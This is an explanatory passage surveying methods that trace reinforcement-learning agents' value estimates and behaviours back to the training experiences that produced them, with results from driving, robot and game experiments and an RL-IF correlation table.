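Exact answers are also possible for an agent that stores its values in a table and records every update. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained such an agent to drive in the CARLA simulator. They then repeated its updates in the original order without selected bad experiences, such as collisions or driving off the road.

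In one state, the agent preferred braking and steering left to accelerating straight ahead, which it valued at 32.53. Removing one experience from training episode 435, in which going straight had taken the car off the road, would have raised that estimate to 41.65, and the agent would have gone straight. The removal would also have raised the estimate for braking and steering left by about 1.5. Bootstrapping can spread the effect of one experience to other actions in this way.

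Irfan and colleagues also kept the experience and removed only its penalty. The agent still preferred to brake, but by 0.48 instead of 6.14. Most of the preference therefore came from the penalty, though the rest of the experience was just enough to make the agent choose braking.

One bad experience was enough to change 25 of the 47 decisions examined, partly because the choices were close. On the full driving task, the two highest estimates typically differed by only 0.009. Each training stage was also run only once, so the results may be specific to this agent.

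Such a replay keeps later experience fixed, whereas a real agent would have behaved differently without the deleted experience and collected different data. Suppose the delivery robot tries a short cut once, gets stuck and then keeps to the main road. Deleting that experience from the log removes all the evidence against the short cut, so the experience appears to have a large influence on the estimate. But if the robot had continued learning without it, it would probably have tried the short cut again, got stuck and ended up with a similar estimate.

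*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) proves that replaying logs can't answer this second question in general. Even replaying every possible log doesn't reveal how the changed learner would alter the data it collects. Rege gives an example with two choices and two rounds in which the two answers have opposite signs. They agree closely when the learning rate is small and the agent keeps trying every action.

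Gottesman and colleagues avoided this problem because they evaluated a fixed policy using records that already existed.

### Why value networks need approximations

A value network has no equation like Mw = c that we can solve again after removing one term. Dann and colleagues note that learning a nonlinear value function is usually non-convex, so training may settle on a solution that is best only among similar ones. The result can depend on the initial weights and the order of the updates. The targets also change with the estimates, so deleting one transition can change every later target. If the agent is still collecting data, the deletion can also change what data it collects.

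The obvious method is to retrain without each transition in turn, but this takes far too long. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated that it would take about 462 days for an agent controlling a simulated humanoid, even if they removed experiences in groups of 5,000. Their own method took less than two days.

The method assigns each group of experiences a random half of the network's parameters and uses only that half when training on the group. It uses the other half to estimate what the agent would have learned without the group. The separation is imperfect because different groups share parameters. Bootstrapping can also pass information between the halves when one contributes to a target that the other learns from.

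To test the method, Hiraoka and colleagues checked whether the half that had trained on an experience had a smaller TD error on it than the other half. It did for more than 90% of experiences on all four simulated robots, compared with 50% expected by chance. This shows that the two halves learned different things, but the test doesn't compare the predicted influence with the effect of actual retraining.

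They also looked for the group of experiences that most damaged the value estimates. In the two worst of ten humanoid runs, removing that group's influence reduced their measure of error from about 30 to 20. The harmful experiences tended to come from early in training.

### Tracing one round of learning

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, studied agents trained with PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of experience and learning from it. They limited their analysis to one such round, during which the batch stays fixed. Their method, adapted from TracIn, estimates how much a small update on one record would immediately change a given output of the network. The estimate is proportional to the dot product of two gradients, one for the output and one for the record's training objective.

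For a linear value function, one TD update on state s changes the estimate for another state z by

α × δ × [x(s) · x(z)]

In the A-B-C example, C and A share only the constant feature, so an update on C changes the estimate for A by αδ. If all the weights start at zero, the first update on C has no immediate effect because its TD error is 0. At the fixed point the error is −5, so each visit to C lowers the estimate for A by 5α. A score from the first round would therefore miss C's influence.

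Hu and colleagues traced the probability of an action and a stand-in for the agent's return, rather than a value estimate, but their results still revealed a problem with value estimates. PPO rates an action by its advantage over the agent's usual behaviour, which it calculates using the value network. In a small grid game called FrozenLake, Hu and colleagues compared these advantages with averages from many simulated continuations. In the records scored as most harmful, the advantages often had large errors and many had the wrong sign, so the agent was learning to repeat bad actions or avoid good ones.

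They then removed the records with harmful scores and repeated the round, which usually improved the agent. Doing this throughout training cut the rounds needed to match ordinary PPO by 20% to 67%, depending on the task. Removing random records instead made learning worse than ordinary PPO. The scores are therefore informative, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a score has no clear meaning as a prediction of what would have happened without that record.

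### Checking predictions against retraining

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended the calculation over several rounds. The method follows a small change in the weights through later updates, and can include that change's effect on the data the agent collects. In the game Lunar Lander, the researchers found records that seemed harmful at first but helped the agent in later rounds.

They tested the predictions by retraining agents without various subsets of the data, over two rounds, and letting the retrained agents collect new experience. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects for two simulated robots, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

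| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF without changes in data collection | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF with changes in data collection | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF's predictions were better than TracIn's but still only weakly related to the real effects. Including changes in data collection made almost no difference. That may not hold over longer periods or with larger updates, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it always does.

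Even so, using the scores to filter the data reduced the new experience needed to match ordinary training by 42.8% on average. Filtering can succeed if the removed records are harmful on average. But tracing one estimate to the experience that produced it requires the individual scores to be right, and a correlation of about 0.2 is weak evidence that they are.

Part of the error may come from the training procedure. The formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most agents use an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found that ignoring this difference was the largest source of error in similar methods, and that the learning rate and length of training also mattered. Its experiments used classifiers and language models, so the relative importance of these factors could be different in reinforcement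 learning.

Another way to test an attribution method is to create a behaviour whose cause is already known. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) created such a behaviour in a small language model during reinforcement learning, then checked whether attribution methods could find the training steps responsible. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without using any information about the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of three training runs, this ranking matched or beat the best method that used such information. A method can therefore seem to find the cause of a behaviour when it has mostly found the steps that changed the model most. Results for individual model outputs also varied between training runs, so Nautiyal concludes that one run isn't enough to tell which outputs taught the behaviour.
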